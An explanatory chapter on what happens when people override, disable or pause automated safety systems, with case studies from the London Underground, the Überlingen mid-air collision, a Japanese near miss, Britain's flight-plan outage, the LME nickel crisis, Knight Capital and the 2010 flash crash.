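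London Underground's alarms stop a train only if part of it is still at a platform. Otherwise, the train continues to the next station, where staff can deal with an emergency more easily. This train had moved only about five metres, so the alarm stopped it with part of the first car in the tunnel. The rules therefore required the driver to investigate before opening the doors, so that passengers would not step out beside a live rail. If the whole train had still been at the platform, the driver would have had to open the doors first.

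Passengers in other cars also pulled alarms, seven in all. The driver could speak to only one car at a time through the alarm system. The driver thought there was only one alarm, misheard "fire" as "fight", and then went to investigate without a portable radio. Controllers saw on camera that people were climbing out of the train but couldn't reach the driver to report it.

The first passenger climbed out between two cars about 100 seconds after the train stopped. About 13 people, including children, escaped this way and risked falling onto the track. The driver opened the doors just under four minutes after the stop. Nobody reported an injury, but about 800 people had to leave the station, most of them by a long spiral staircase.

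The stop also affected other trains, which fits the label "networked" that *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) gives railway stops. Westbound service stopped for 19 minutes, and another train stalled in the tunnel behind. Trains then passed through Holland Park without stopping until the station reopened.

Controllers could have stopped the train in a safer place. Staff at the previous station had reported the burning smell, giving controllers 73 seconds to radio the driver and hold the train at the Holland Park platform. Nobody did, possibly because two controllers were changing shifts. RAIB found that passengers would probably not have climbed out if the train had been held at the platform. The case therefore supports stopping the train slightly earlier, with the doors open, rather than ignoring the smoke.

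RAIB made six recommendations, including better training in handling multiple alarms, a clearer alarm system and a requirement for drivers to carry radios when they leave the cab. A letter from the rail regulator in October 2015 listed all six as implemented (Eyles, 2015). But in May 2023, an alarm stopped another smoky train as it left Clapham Common station, with two cars in the tunnel and the doors closed. Nearly 100 passengers climbed out, according to RAIL's *RAIB releases report into uncontrolled evacuation at Clapham Common* (2024).

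London Underground had used the Holland Park incident as a training example for some years, according to a statement by RAIB (2024). Yet RAIB's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (2024) found that staff lacked the procedures and training to manage passengers who were quickly becoming alarmed. The report identified London Underground's failure to fully apply and retain the lessons of the earlier incident as a possible underlying factor.

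## What happens when air traffic controllers contradict or replace automatic systems?

An air traffic controller who is unsure can't stop a cruising jet the way a rail signaller can hold every train at a red signal. Two jets on crossing paths may approach each other at 22 kilometres a minute, as two did over southern Germany in 2002. Controllers therefore separate aircraft well in advance. If they fail to, an automatic system on board instructs the pilots to climb or descend. Pilots are in danger when the controller and the system give them conflicting instructions at the same time.

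### How TCAS separates two aircraft

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) works without any equipment on the ground. It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply automatically with their altitude. An antenna finds the direction of each reply, and the system calculates the distance from the delay before the reply arrives. The computer then projects the flight paths of both aircraft and recalculates every second how soon they will be closest to each other.

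BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident investigators' report on the 2002 collision, describes how TCAS acts in two stages at cruising altitude. About 48 seconds before the aircraft would be closest, an alert prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft, but not to manoeuvre yet. At about 35 seconds, TCAS issues an order to climb or descend, known as a resolution advisory. If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate by radio so that one crew gets an order to climb and the other to descend. The pilots have five seconds to begin the manoeuvre, and should climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute.

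Suppose two aircraft are at the same altitude and the first descends as ordered. After the five-second reaction time, 30 seconds remain. Leaving out the time needed to reach full speed, the gap depends on the second crew:

| What the second aircraft does | Vertical gap when the paths cross |
|---|---|
| Climbs as ordered | 1,500 feet |
| Stays level | 750 feet |
| Descends at the same rate | None |

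Flying opposite to a TCAS order is therefore much worse than ignoring it. Germany had already warned pilots in its published flight information in 2000 that if they decided not to follow an order, they should never manoeuvre against it, because the system might be coordinating with another aircraft without their knowledge.

TCAS fits the definition of an automated controller less closely than a protection relay does, because pilots have to carry out its instructions. But it issues those instructions automatically, and a pilot who flies against them has overridden it.

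### Fifty seconds over Überlingen

Late on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, and a Boeing cargo jet with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, on Lake Constance, and their paths crossed at a right angle. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both because Germany had delegated that part of its airspace to Switzerland.

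| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to traffic |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | The controller finishes speaking, and the Tupolev's crew begin to descend. TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 34 | The Boeing's captain has switched off the autopilot and is starting to descend |
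| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the order to climb. The instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear them |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster, and the copilot points this out too |
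| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The controller instructed the Tupolev's crew before TCAS issued its orders, and never knew that it had issued any. The crew overrode the system after they had already begun the manoeuvre the controller had told them to make. The controller's second instruction cut short their discussion and seemed to confirm their choice. The controller then wrongly told them that the Boeing was ahead and to the right. It was to the left, so the instructor searched the wrong part of the sky.

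Either the controller's plan or the TCAS orders alone would have kept the aircraft apart. Each aircraft lost about 1,100 feet before the collision, so if the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed well below it. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, found in simulations that the first pair of TCAS orders would also have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them.

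TCAS can reverse its instructions when a crew flies the wrong way, but it did not do so in this accident. One condition for a reversal was that the aircraft had already moved more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. Because both were descending at nearly the same rate, they stayed within 100 feet of each other. Designers had set such conditions to prevent frequent reversals, which would have reduced pilots' trust in the system. Before the accident, they had also developed a modification that, in Eurocontrol's simulation, would have produced a reversal and enough separation if the Boeing's crew obeyed it.

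### One controller and two workstations

The BFU found that the controller should have told the Tupolev to descend at least a minute earlier. Two controllers were on the night shift, but one had gone to rest about 20 minutes before the collision, a practice managers had tolerated for years. The remaining controller was covering two workstations with separate radio frequencies and guiding a delayed Airbus towards Friedrichshafen.

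Technicians were reorganising the control centre's airspace sectors that night, and the work affected three kinds of equipment:

- **Radar.** The system was running in a fallback mode, which required controllers to keep aircraft at least 7 nautical miles apart instead of 5.
- **Conflict alerts.** The fallback mode had no visual alert, which would have warned the controller about two and a half minutes before the collision. The controller did not realise this. A separate audible alert sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room noticed it.
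- **Telephones.** The main system was off for more than ten minutes, and the backup had a fault. The controller tried seven times to call Friedrichshafen about the Airbus.

Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, could see the danger on their own radar. Their alert went off about two minutes before the collision, and they tried eleven times to phone Zurich. They could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but the rules required them to coordinate with Zurich first. The BFU agreed with their decision not to broadcast, because the warning would probably have confused everyone and it was unclear whether either crew was listening.

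BFU judged the fallback radar good enough for safe operation, and one controller capable of handling three aircraft. Each judgement is fair by itself, but together the two restrictions removed two safeguards. A second controller could have watched the two jets while the first dealt with the Airbus, and a visual alert could have drawn the first controller's attention back to the jets in time. The second controller was absent because of a staffing habit, and the alert was unavailable because of maintenance whose effects the written instructions did not explain.

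### Which order should the crew have followed?

The Tupolev's operations manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS order. It also described the controller's instructions and the crew's own lookout as the most important means of avoiding a collision, with TCAS as an additional aid. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean that the controller had priority. The rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, left pilots free to use their best judgement.

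The crew had little experience with TCAS to make up for these gaps. Russia did not require it on domestic flights, and the pilots had learned to use it in classrooms and a parked aircraft, without simulator practice. The Boeing's pilots had practised responding to TCAS orders in a simulator.

Controllers had a clearer rule. They had to stop trying to change an aircraft's path once its pilot reported a TCAS manoeuvre. But this depended on the report getting through, and the Boeing's crew made theirs 23 seconds after the TCAS order to descend. The captain had been flying alone because the copilot had gone to the lavatory, and the controller's call to the Tupolev was occupying the frequency. When the crew reported, both pilots began speaking at once, and a call from the Airbus drowned out the rest.

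BFU named the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's descent against the TCAS order as the immediate causes. It also blamed the contradictory rules and the management of the night shift. The accident meets all four parts of the test for harm elsewhere. An automatic system was working, and the Tupolev's crew acted against it while trying to save their own aircraft. Their decision also killed two people on another aircraft. The harm would almost certainly have been smaller if they had climbed, and BFU believes they would have climbed if the controller had not spoken first.

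### The near miss over Japan

A similar conflict had arisen 17 months earlier. On 31 January 2001, a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 was climbing towards 39,000 feet near Yaizu, on Japan's Pacific coast, while a DC-10 from the same airline was cruising at 37,000 feet. A trainee controller meant to tell the DC-10 to descend but gave the instruction to the 747. The trainee had been busy. According to EUROCONTROL's *The Briefing Room* (2006), the position had handled 14 aircraft and made 37 radio transmissions between 15:43 and 15:52.

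TCAS then ordered the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The DC-10's crew obeyed, but the 747's captain continued the descent that the controller had requested. Tokyo Weekender's *On this Day in Japan* reports that the captain later told investigators the engines were not producing enough thrust for a climb, and that climbing might have caused a stall. The trainee's supervisor tried to correct the mistake but told "flight 957" to climb. The 747 was flight 907, and there was no flight 957 in the area.

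The aircraft missed each other by about 135 metres, although Fullbrook (2002) puts the distance at 10 metres. Fullbrook credits the DC-10's pilot with preventing the collision, while *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001* credits the 747's crew, whose last-second manoeuvre injured 100 people on their aircraft. Nobody on the DC-10 was hurt, and all 677 people on the two aircraft survived.

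Daylight probably made much of the difference, because the 747's captain could see the DC-10 and judge its height. At Überlingen, the Tupolev's crew saw the Boeing's lights almost a minute before the collision, but on a moonless night they could not tell whether it was above or below them. Even in daylight, a crew has very little time to respond to what they see. The Japanese pilots were fortunate, so their escape is weak evidence that looking out of the window can make up for disobeying TCAS.

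The Japanese investigators recommended that TCAS orders take precedence over controllers' instructions. They published their report in July 2002, the month of the Überlingen collision, too late to help the crews there.

### The rule that TCAS comes first

The BFU similarly recommended in October 2002 that pilots follow TCAS whether the controller's conflicting instruction came before, during or after the TCAS order, unless doing so was too dangerous. ICAO changed its rules in November 2003. Aero Corner's *A Government Inspection Jet Crossed an ANA 767’s Approach Path at Haneda* explains that pilots must now follow a TCAS order even if it contradicts the controller.

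The argument for giving TCAS priority over controllers is that it has more current information in the last half minute before a collision. The radar picture in Zurich was updated every 12 seconds and first clearly showed the Boeing's descent eight seconds before the collision. When the controller told the Tupolev's crew that the Boeing was at 36,000 feet, the Boeing had already descended about 400 feet. TCAS recalculated every second and could send coordinated instructions to both crews at once, while a controller has to speak to them one after the other. Several minutes earlier, the controller has the advantage, because radar and flight plans show the surrounding traffic and where each aircraft is going.

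A fixed rule about which command takes precedence also spares a crew from having to work out who has made a mistake. The Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds between the TCAS order and the collision, and they spent some of that time discussing whom to obey. AI agents that receive conflicting commands may need such a rule as well.

Crews do not always follow TCAS orders. The ACAS II Bulletin's *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022), published 21 years after the Japanese case, called following the TCAS order its most important lesson. That suggests the aviation authorities could not take compliance for granted, but it doesn't indicate how often crews disobey.

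Even a crew that obeys immediately may not be safe:

- **The other crew may disobey.** BFU found that the Boeing's pilots had reacted correctly at Überlingen, and they died. Better reversal logic reduces this risk but still needs at least one crew to respond in time.
- **TCAS may not detect the other aircraft.** It can't detect one without a working transponder, and it can't issue an order if the transponder doesn't report altitude.
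- **The manoeuvre may be unsafe.** The 747's captain feared a stall, and an exception for dangerous manoeuvres leaves pilots to judge this in seconds. Near the ground, TCAS stops issuing orders, and the Tupolev's manual gave warnings about terrain priority over TCAS.
- **The equipment may be out of service.** Airliners carried only one TCAS unit, and the rules allowed them to fly for up to ten days after it failed.

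The controller may also go on directing other traffic without knowing that a crew has left its assigned altitude. BFU therefore recommended that aircraft send TCAS orders to the ground automatically. At Überlingen, the controller repeated the instruction seven seconds after the TCAS orders. An automatic message could have prevented this repetition, though it would not have undone the first instruction, and it would have had to appear on the screen faster than the 12-second radar update.

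### Britain's flight-plan system stops

Controllers also need automatic systems for much less urgent work. Before a flight enters their airspace, they need its flight plan, which gives the route and altitude. On 28 August 2023, the system that processes these plans for NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company, shut itself down. It had processed more than 15 million plans since September 2018, according to The Stack.

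Airport Industry-News reports that one flight plan contained two waypoints with the same name in different places, both outside British airspace. The software could not handle this and stopped processing all plans, so staff had to work manually. Because the trigger was an automatic stop, the failure is not a case of harm from an override. International Airport Review's *UK Civil Aviation Authority to launch independent review of NATS technical failure* describes the shutdown as a measure to maintain safety.

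The software's shutdown was safe in one sense because it kept possibly incorrect flight data away from controllers, but it also removed a service that every airline flying through British airspace depended on. If the software had set the faulty plan aside for a person to check, the other flights might have continued normally. That would have been safe only if the fault was confined to that plan, which the designers would have had to establish in advance.

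The way support was organised delayed the system's recovery. A junior engineer at NATS' headquarters began checks immediately, but 34 minutes passed before anyone contacted a more senior engineer, according to Newswav (2024). That engineer tried to fix the system remotely, but its design made it hard to verify the engineer's login details. A manual fallback is more useful if the people who can restore the automatic system have access to it.

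### How flight restrictions spread delay

Manual entry is much slower than automatic processing, so fewer flights can depart, and a few hours of restrictions can disrupt travel for days. As a hypothetical example, suppose airlines file 300 flight plans an hour and staff can enter only 60 by hand. After three hours, 720 flights are waiting. The system then recovers, but the airports and airspace can handle only 330 flights an hour, 30 more than usual. Clearing the backlog would take 24 hours even if airports stayed open all night, so airlines would have to cancel many of the flights.

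Delays also spread beyond the restricted airspace, because airlines use the same aircraft and crews for several flights a day. If a plane waits three hours in Manchester before flying to Rome, passengers on its next flight, from Rome to Athens, will also leave late, even though their route doesn't enter British airspace. The crew may then reach their legal limit on working hours, in which case the airline has to find replacements or cancel the flight.

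Passengers from cancelled flights then compete for the few empty seats on later ones. If planes have 180 seats and are 90 per cent full, each cancelled flight leaves 162 people needing seats and each later flight has room for 18 of them, so rebooking everyone would fill nine later flights. The British failure happened on a bank holiday, one of the year's busiest days for air travel, when there were probably even fewer spare seats.

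The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers, according to The Independent (2024). Some were stranded abroad for several days. Newswav (2024) reports that the independent review panel considered the financial cost to passengers "very considerable" and their stress and anxiety at least as serious. The airline association IATA estimated that refunds, rebooking, hotels and meals cost airlines about £100 million. Ryanair and several other airlines wanted NATS to be liable for the disruption it causes. Without such liability, NATS decides how much to spend on backup systems but bears only part of the cost when they are inadequate.

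The panel's final report, the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), contained 34 recommendations. According to The Independent, these included that NATS should review its contingency arrangements and warn airlines and airports earlier about possible disruption. An airline warned of restrictions can cancel a flight before passengers leave home, or keep an aircraft where it will be needed the next morning, even though the warning doesn't help staff enter flight plans any faster.

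## What happens when trading limits are lifted or one market is paused?

Electronic exchanges match buyers and sellers automatically, and most also restrict trading automatically when prices move too fast. A trading halt stops all trades for a set time. A price band lets trading continue but rejects orders priced too far from a recent price. The European markets regulator, ESMA, uses the term "circuit breaker" for both, though many traders use it only for halts.

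Lifting a trading limit or pausing one market can hurt people who never traded there, because markets affect one another through prices. A US share may trade on a dozen exchanges at once, and a jump in the London nickel price can leave a steelmaker in China owing its bank millions of dollars the same morning.

### Two bands on the nickel price

Metal companies around the world use London Metal Exchange (LME) prices in their contracts. Most of the LME's business is in contracts for delivery in three months, and about 95 per cent of trading in these takes place on an electronic platform, open from 1am to 7pm London time. In March 2025, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined the LME £9.2 million over how it ran that platform's price bands. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) gives the fullest public account of what happened.

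The platform had two kinds of price band. The dynamic band limited the price gap between one order and the next, mainly to catch typing errors and faulty trading programs. The static band limited how far the price could move in about an hour, to contain the effect of a rush of orders in one direction. Staff could choose between three widths. At the widest setting for nickel, the dynamic band was $470 a tonne and the static band was five times that, or $2,350.

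LME made the static bands this wide so that they would not interfere with genuine trading, and no metal had hit one before March 2022. LME never told traders that the bands existed and barely mentioned them in its manuals. In January 2021, consultants who reviewed its rules concluded that it had no adequate way to curb volatility. According to LME, they concluded this because they did not know about the static bands. LME managers replied that the bands would limit price moves, but in their reply they did not account for the staff who ran the bands sometimes switching them off when prices were volatile.

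Nickel was already expensive in early 2022, and its price rose further after Russia, a major producer, invaded Ukraine. On Monday 7 March, the price hit the static band soon after trading opened. A team in Hong Kong, usually two people, monitored the platform overnight. Between about 1:47am and shortly after 2:04am, the team raised the band in four steps from $2,350 to $6,000 to keep up with the price.

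| London time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 March, 1:00 | Nickel opens at $29,770 a tonne |
| About 2:04 | The static band reaches $6,000 |
| 9:00 | The clearing house calls for a record $5.1 billion from members |
| 18:59 | Trading closes at $50,300 |
| 8 March, 1:00 | Trading reopens |
| 4:49 | The price passes $60,000, and staff suspend both bands |
| 5:44 | The price passes $70,000 |
| 6:08 | The price reaches $101,365 |
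| 6:33 | The price falls back to $80,010 |
| 8:15 | LME suspends nickel trading |

### Why staff suspended the bands

By 4:49am on Tuesday, the Hong Kong team had no adjustments left to make. The platform was still rejecting orders, and traders were phoning and emailing to ask for wider bands. The team believed, as its training and instructions had taught, that its most important job was to let genuine trades through. London colleagues had suspended the nickel bands several times on Monday and warned in their handover email that this could happen again overnight. Staff had also suspended bands in the tin and copper markets since March 2021.

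Staff knew that suspending the price bands carried a risk. An internal report in October 2021 had warned that a mistyped order or a faulty program could get through while the bands were off, but it had not considered that genuine orders could also push the price out of control. On the night they suspended the bands, a member of the Hong Kong team suggested creating an even wider setting so that nobody would have to suspend them. The software did not let staff suspend the dynamic band without also suspending the static one. The locomotives parked above Lac-Mégantic had a similar flaw, since shutting one down by hand also disabled its automatic restart.

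The dynamic band had kept consecutive trades within $540 of each other. At 6:04am, with the band off, two trades eight seconds apart differed by $5,300.

### How a rising price threatened the exchange's members

A trader who has promised to deliver nickel at a fixed price is "short" and loses money when the price rises. Suppose a producer sells 6,000 tonnes of its future output at $25,000 a tonne, and the price then rises to $50,000. The producer has lost $150 million on the contract, but its metal is worth $150 million more, so overall it is no poorer. The clearing house, which guarantees every trade, still collects the loss in cash through the producer's broker, often within hours. This demand for cash is called a margin call, and the producer can't meet it with metal it has not yet mined.

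A producer that can't raise the cash for a margin call may have to buy back its contracts to stop the losses. Those purchases push the price up further, so other short traders face larger margin calls and may have to buy as well. A member described this cascade to the LME on Monday morning when asking for a price limit. Several members were late with that day's payments, and one margin call was still unpaid that evening.

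At 7:24am on Tuesday, the clearing house automatically generated margin calls totalling $19.7 billion. LME's managers expected several members to default if they had to pay. On both Monday and Tuesday, margin calls came to about $600 million for each $1,000 that the nickel price had risen since the previous close, which allows a rough estimate of the effect the bands could have had.

If staff had left the static band at $6,000 an hour and made no further adjustments, the price could not have gone much above $72,000 by 6:08am. At the original $2,350 an hour, it would have stayed below about $65,000. But at $6,000 an hour, it could have passed $80,000 by the next margin call at 9am, and the members would have owed about as much as they did without a band. The band would have slowed the rise, which would have helped only if someone with the authority to stop trading had been awake to do so.

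### Why senior managers did not know

Only senior managers could suspend the market, and they were all in London and off duty at night. The Hong Kong team had their phone numbers but little guidance on when to call. A manager told the FCA that LME had avoided being "prescriptive" so that experienced staff could use their judgement.

The managers had spent much of Monday discussing whether nickel trading was still orderly. A committee considered limiting the three-month price but decided the idea needed more work. It instead capped the price premium on contracts for immediate delivery, which did not limit the three-month price, the one that was soaring. That evening the LME assured the FCA that executives would keep monitoring nickel and could suspend trading in it. Nobody told the Hong Kong team about these discussions or asked it to phone if the price kept rising.

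The team reported the rising price through the usual emails, which went to mailboxes that nobody read at night. At 5:04am it emailed senior managers in its own department that it had suspended the bands. A board member happened to wake at about half past five and saw the price on a phone app. The senior managers then agreed to stop trading, but none of those dealing with the crisis that morning knew that the bands were off or asked how the price could have risen so fast if the bands had been working. They found out around 9 March that the bands had been suspended.

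The FCA asked LME about the static bands on 6 April but did not find out until 19 May. LME had no reliable log of its band settings and had to piece one together afterwards. The FCA does not accuse LME of deliberately misleading anyone.

### How much of the nickel crisis came from the override

Large positions outside the exchange contributed most to the price swings between 4 and 8 March, according to the FCA and an independent review that LME commissioned. Many clients had gone short through private contracts with banks and brokers, which often hedge such contracts with a matching short position on the exchange. When a client can't pay, the bank or broker may have to buy on the exchange to close that position, which raises the price for everyone there. LME could see the trades these firms made on the exchange but not the private contracts behind them. Journalists reported at the time that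 the Chinese metals group Tsingshan held the largest short position.

The crisis was well under way before the Hong Kong team suspended the bands on Tuesday. The price had risen by more than 65 per cent on Monday, though the bands were not fully in force that day, because staff had widened them and London had switched them off several times. The suspension made the surge faster and probably higher. The price lost a fifth of its value within 25 minutes of its peak, which suggests that few traders were willing to buy at $100,000.

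The LME case clearly meets the first two parts of the four-part test, because automatic limits were working and staff disabled them. It also meets the third, because the team was trying to help traders place orders, and the harm threatened members who owed margin and traders whose deals LME later cancelled. It probably meets the fourth for the overnight spike, but it is unclear whether it does for the crisis as a whole.

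Shanghai's futures exchange had its own circuit breaker, which suspended nickel trading after a 12 per cent rise on Monday and again after a 15 per cent rise on Tuesday. Trading there had not resumed by 4:42am London time, while London stayed open. Some traders who could no longer buy in Shanghai may have turned to London, but the FCA's account contains no direct evidence of this. On Monday the Hong Kong team asked London whether LME should also consider a circuit breaker for such a big move, and a colleague replied that LME didn't have one.

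### Who gained and who lost when LME cancelled the trades

Later on Tuesday, LME cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight, worth about $13.4 billion in total. It also calculated members' margin from Monday's closing price, which spared them the $19.7 billion call. Short traders who had bought back their contracts at $80,000 or $100,000 no longer had to honour those purchases. Those who had not bought back also benefited, because they did not have to post margin based on Tuesday's prices.

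Traders who had sold on Tuesday morning lost out when their trades were cancelled. A fund that had bought 1,000 tonnes at $48,000 a tonne and sold them that morning at $90,000 lost its $42 million profit and got its nickel back. Some traders had also matched a sale in London with a purchase elsewhere. If a trader had sold at $80,000 on the exchange and bought at $78,000 from a private dealer, the cancellation removed only the sale, and the trader was left with expensive metal.

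The financial firms Elliott Associates and Jane Street sued LME for a combined $472 million. LME replied that the market had been disorderly and that letting the trades stand would have risked a chain of defaults. The High Court in London ruled for the exchange in November 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision in October 2024. The courts considered only whether LME had the power to cancel the trades and used it lawfully. The FCA's fine dealt with whether the exchange should have let the situation arise.

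The LME did not contest the fine, and settling early reduced it by 30 per cent. The exchange has since introduced daily price limits and weekly reports of large private positions. It kept nickel trading closed during Asian hours until March 2023.

One of the exchange's arguments against suspending nickel trading sooner is still worth taking seriously. On Monday a board member had worried that a suspension would only build up "pent up volatility" for when trading resumed. When nickel reopened on 16 March, the price did move by its daily limit for several days in a row, but it fell, and no chain of defaults followed.

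### How Knight Capital's repair spread the fault

On 1 August 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital sent millions of unintended share orders to the market in about 45 minutes. The loss of more than $460 million brought it close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

The fault began in a router, a program that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme aimed at small investors, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the router's eight servers. Knight did not require anyone to check the work, according to the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US share markets.

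Each order for the new programme carried a flag that determined which code the router ran. Knight had reused a flag that once started an old function called Power Peg. The flag started the new code on the seven updated servers but still started Power Peg on the eighth.

Power Peg was supposed to stop once it had filled the customer's order. If a customer wanted 500 shares and the router bought 100 at a time, Power Peg would stop after five purchases. But Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003, and in 2005 it moved the part that counted the purchases without testing Power Peg again. As a result, Power Peg kept sending orders after the customer's order had been filled.

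Knight's staff tried to find the problem while the system was still trading. They understandably suspected the new code, because the trouble had started on its first day, and in one attempted fix they removed it from the seven servers where it had been working correctly. But customers' orders were still arriving with the flag, which now started Power Peg on those servers too. If these orders were spread evenly across the eight servers, the fault affected one in eight orders before the code was removed and all of them afterwards.

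A rollback is safe only if everything that interacts with the older version is compatible with it. Cloud services have the same problem. At Knight, staff restored the old software but kept sending it new orders. The rollback would have been safe if they had first stopped using the flag or deleted Power Peg. They could also have disconnected the router from the exchanges, which would have stopped the losses even before anyone knew the cause. The SEC found they had no clear guidance on when to do this.

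Several warnings and limits could have helped. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned "Power Peg disabled", but they were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop orders. Senior staff could see the positions growing on a monitor, but it did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

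While processing 212 customer orders, Knight's faulty code made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it did not want in some stocks and owing $3.15 billion of shares in others. Its trading also distorted prices for other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10 per cent. Investors who traded at those prices gained or lost depending on whether they were buying or selling.

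Knight's rollback changed seven automated servers that had been working, and the SEC found that this made the problem worse. The SEC's order does not divide the $460 million into losses from before and after the rollback, so the rollback's share of the damage is unknown. Most of the measurable loss fell on Knight itself, though outside investors were also harmed.

### Five seconds in the flash crash

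On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several per cent in a few minutes and recovered most of the loss within about twenty minutes. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated the fall together. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists their preliminary findings of 18 May and final findings of 30 September.

According to the final findings, a fund company wanted to protect the shares it held against a fall, so at 2:32pm it started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.

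High-frequency firms, which use computers to trade within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon resold them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, for example, its target for the next minute would be to sell 900. If traders passing the same contracts back and forth raised the volume to 50,000, its target would be 4,500, even with no new buyers.

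As futures prices fell, other traders bought futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. At 2:45:28pm, the futures exchange, CME, automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. IFM (2011), a review of the crash from a financial education body, explains that traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades took place. The pause is meant to prevent a chain reaction of stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell once the price falls to a set level. The contract hit its low for the day just as the pause began, and its price recovered afterwards.

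CME Group (2010) credits the pause with giving buyers time to return and with starting the rally in shares. The exchange has an interest in saying so, but a committee advising the two regulators also thought the pause had worked well, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. The committee added that five seconds might not be enough if major news broke. The timing supports both views, although nobody can know what would have happened without the pause.

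### Where the share orders went

Individual shares kept falling after futures had started to recover. Many firms that normally buy and sell shares all day had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved unusually far. Staff then had to decide whether the prices were real and whether the firm could bear the risk of continuing. Some firms quoted worse prices, and others stopped trading altogether.

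The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) slowed down at the same time. When a share's price moved too fast, the exchange switched the share from automatic trading to its human market makers to find buyers. Other exchanges had no such rule and kept going. US rules also let them stop sending orders to another exchange if they believed it had technical problems.

Suppose a share costs about $40 and an investor wants to sell 1,000 at any price. NYSE has buyers for 5,000 shares at $39.90. The other exchanges have buyers for only 200 at $39.90 and 300 at $39.50, and their only other bid is one cent. At NYSE, the investor would get $39.90 for every share. If NYSE is in slow mode and the order goes to the other exchanges, half the shares sell for a cent each and the average price is less than $20.

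Market makers had to quote a price at all times, so those who did not want to trade commonly posted one they never expected anyone to accept. More than 20,000 trades took place at least 60 per cent away from the price of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them. CME called for an end to these quotes and for uniform rules on cancelling trades.

In the first weeks after the slump of May 6, 2010, The Trade's *SEC to use 6 May slump to push reforms* reported a widespread view that NYSE's slow mode had accelerated the selling by slowing one exchange alone. Euromoney's *FX comment* quoted the SEC's chair blaming "disparate trading rules and conventions across the exchanges" for making matters worse. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) treated the role of this mismatch between exchanges as a hypothesis to test.

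The final report put more weight on the firms that withdrew. This seems right, because about 70 per cent of the securities with cancelled trades were exchange-traded funds, and most of those had their main listing on an all-electronic exchange without a slow mode. NYSE's rule may have diverted some orders, but they did so much damage because there were few buyers elsewhere.

### What researchers still dispute

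CME objected that the regulators gave the fund company's program too much prominence. It pointed out that the program made less than 9 per cent of the trades while it was running and that more than half of its sales came as the price was recovering. The regulators countered that the program took twenty minutes, while a sale of this size had previously taken more than five hours. If most of the volume came from fast traders reselling to one another, even a small share of it could be more than the real buyers wanted.

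Andrei Kirilenko and three colleagues examined that day's futures trades and concluded that high-frequency firms did not cause the crash. The firms traded in much the same way during the fall as before it. But they held contracts only briefly, so they could not absorb the fund's sales and at times added to the price movement. David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara argued that trading had become dangerously one-sided hours earlier and had driven market makers away. Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko disputed this, finding that the three researchers' measure peaked after the crash.

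A criminal case later raised another possible cause of the crash. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded futures from a house in west London, with placing large orders he meant to cancel, to push prices down. He pleaded guilty the following year to fraud and spoofing, the name for this practice. The plea doesn't establish how much the spoofing contributed to the crash. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin studied the order data and doubted that spoofing had caused the crash, which they blamed on nervous markets and the fund's selling.

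Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen's explanation is the most relevant to pauses. Traders normally keep the index futures and a fund that holds the same shares at nearly the same price by buying whichever is cheaper. Menkveld and Yueshen found that this link broke down shortly before the worst of the crash, so buyers in one market could no longer absorb the selling in the other.

Whatever started the fall, the futures market was short of buyers by 2:45pm. The five-second pause gave buyers a chance to come back.

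### When does a pause calm a market?

The usual lesson from 2010 is that linked markets should pause together, because NYSE slowed down alone and orders went elsewhere. The SEC acted on this quickly, approving rules in June 2010 under which a dozen exchanges would all pause trading in a share that moved too far (Federal Register, *Order Granting Accelerated Approval to Proposed Rule Changes Relating to Trading Pauses*, 2010).

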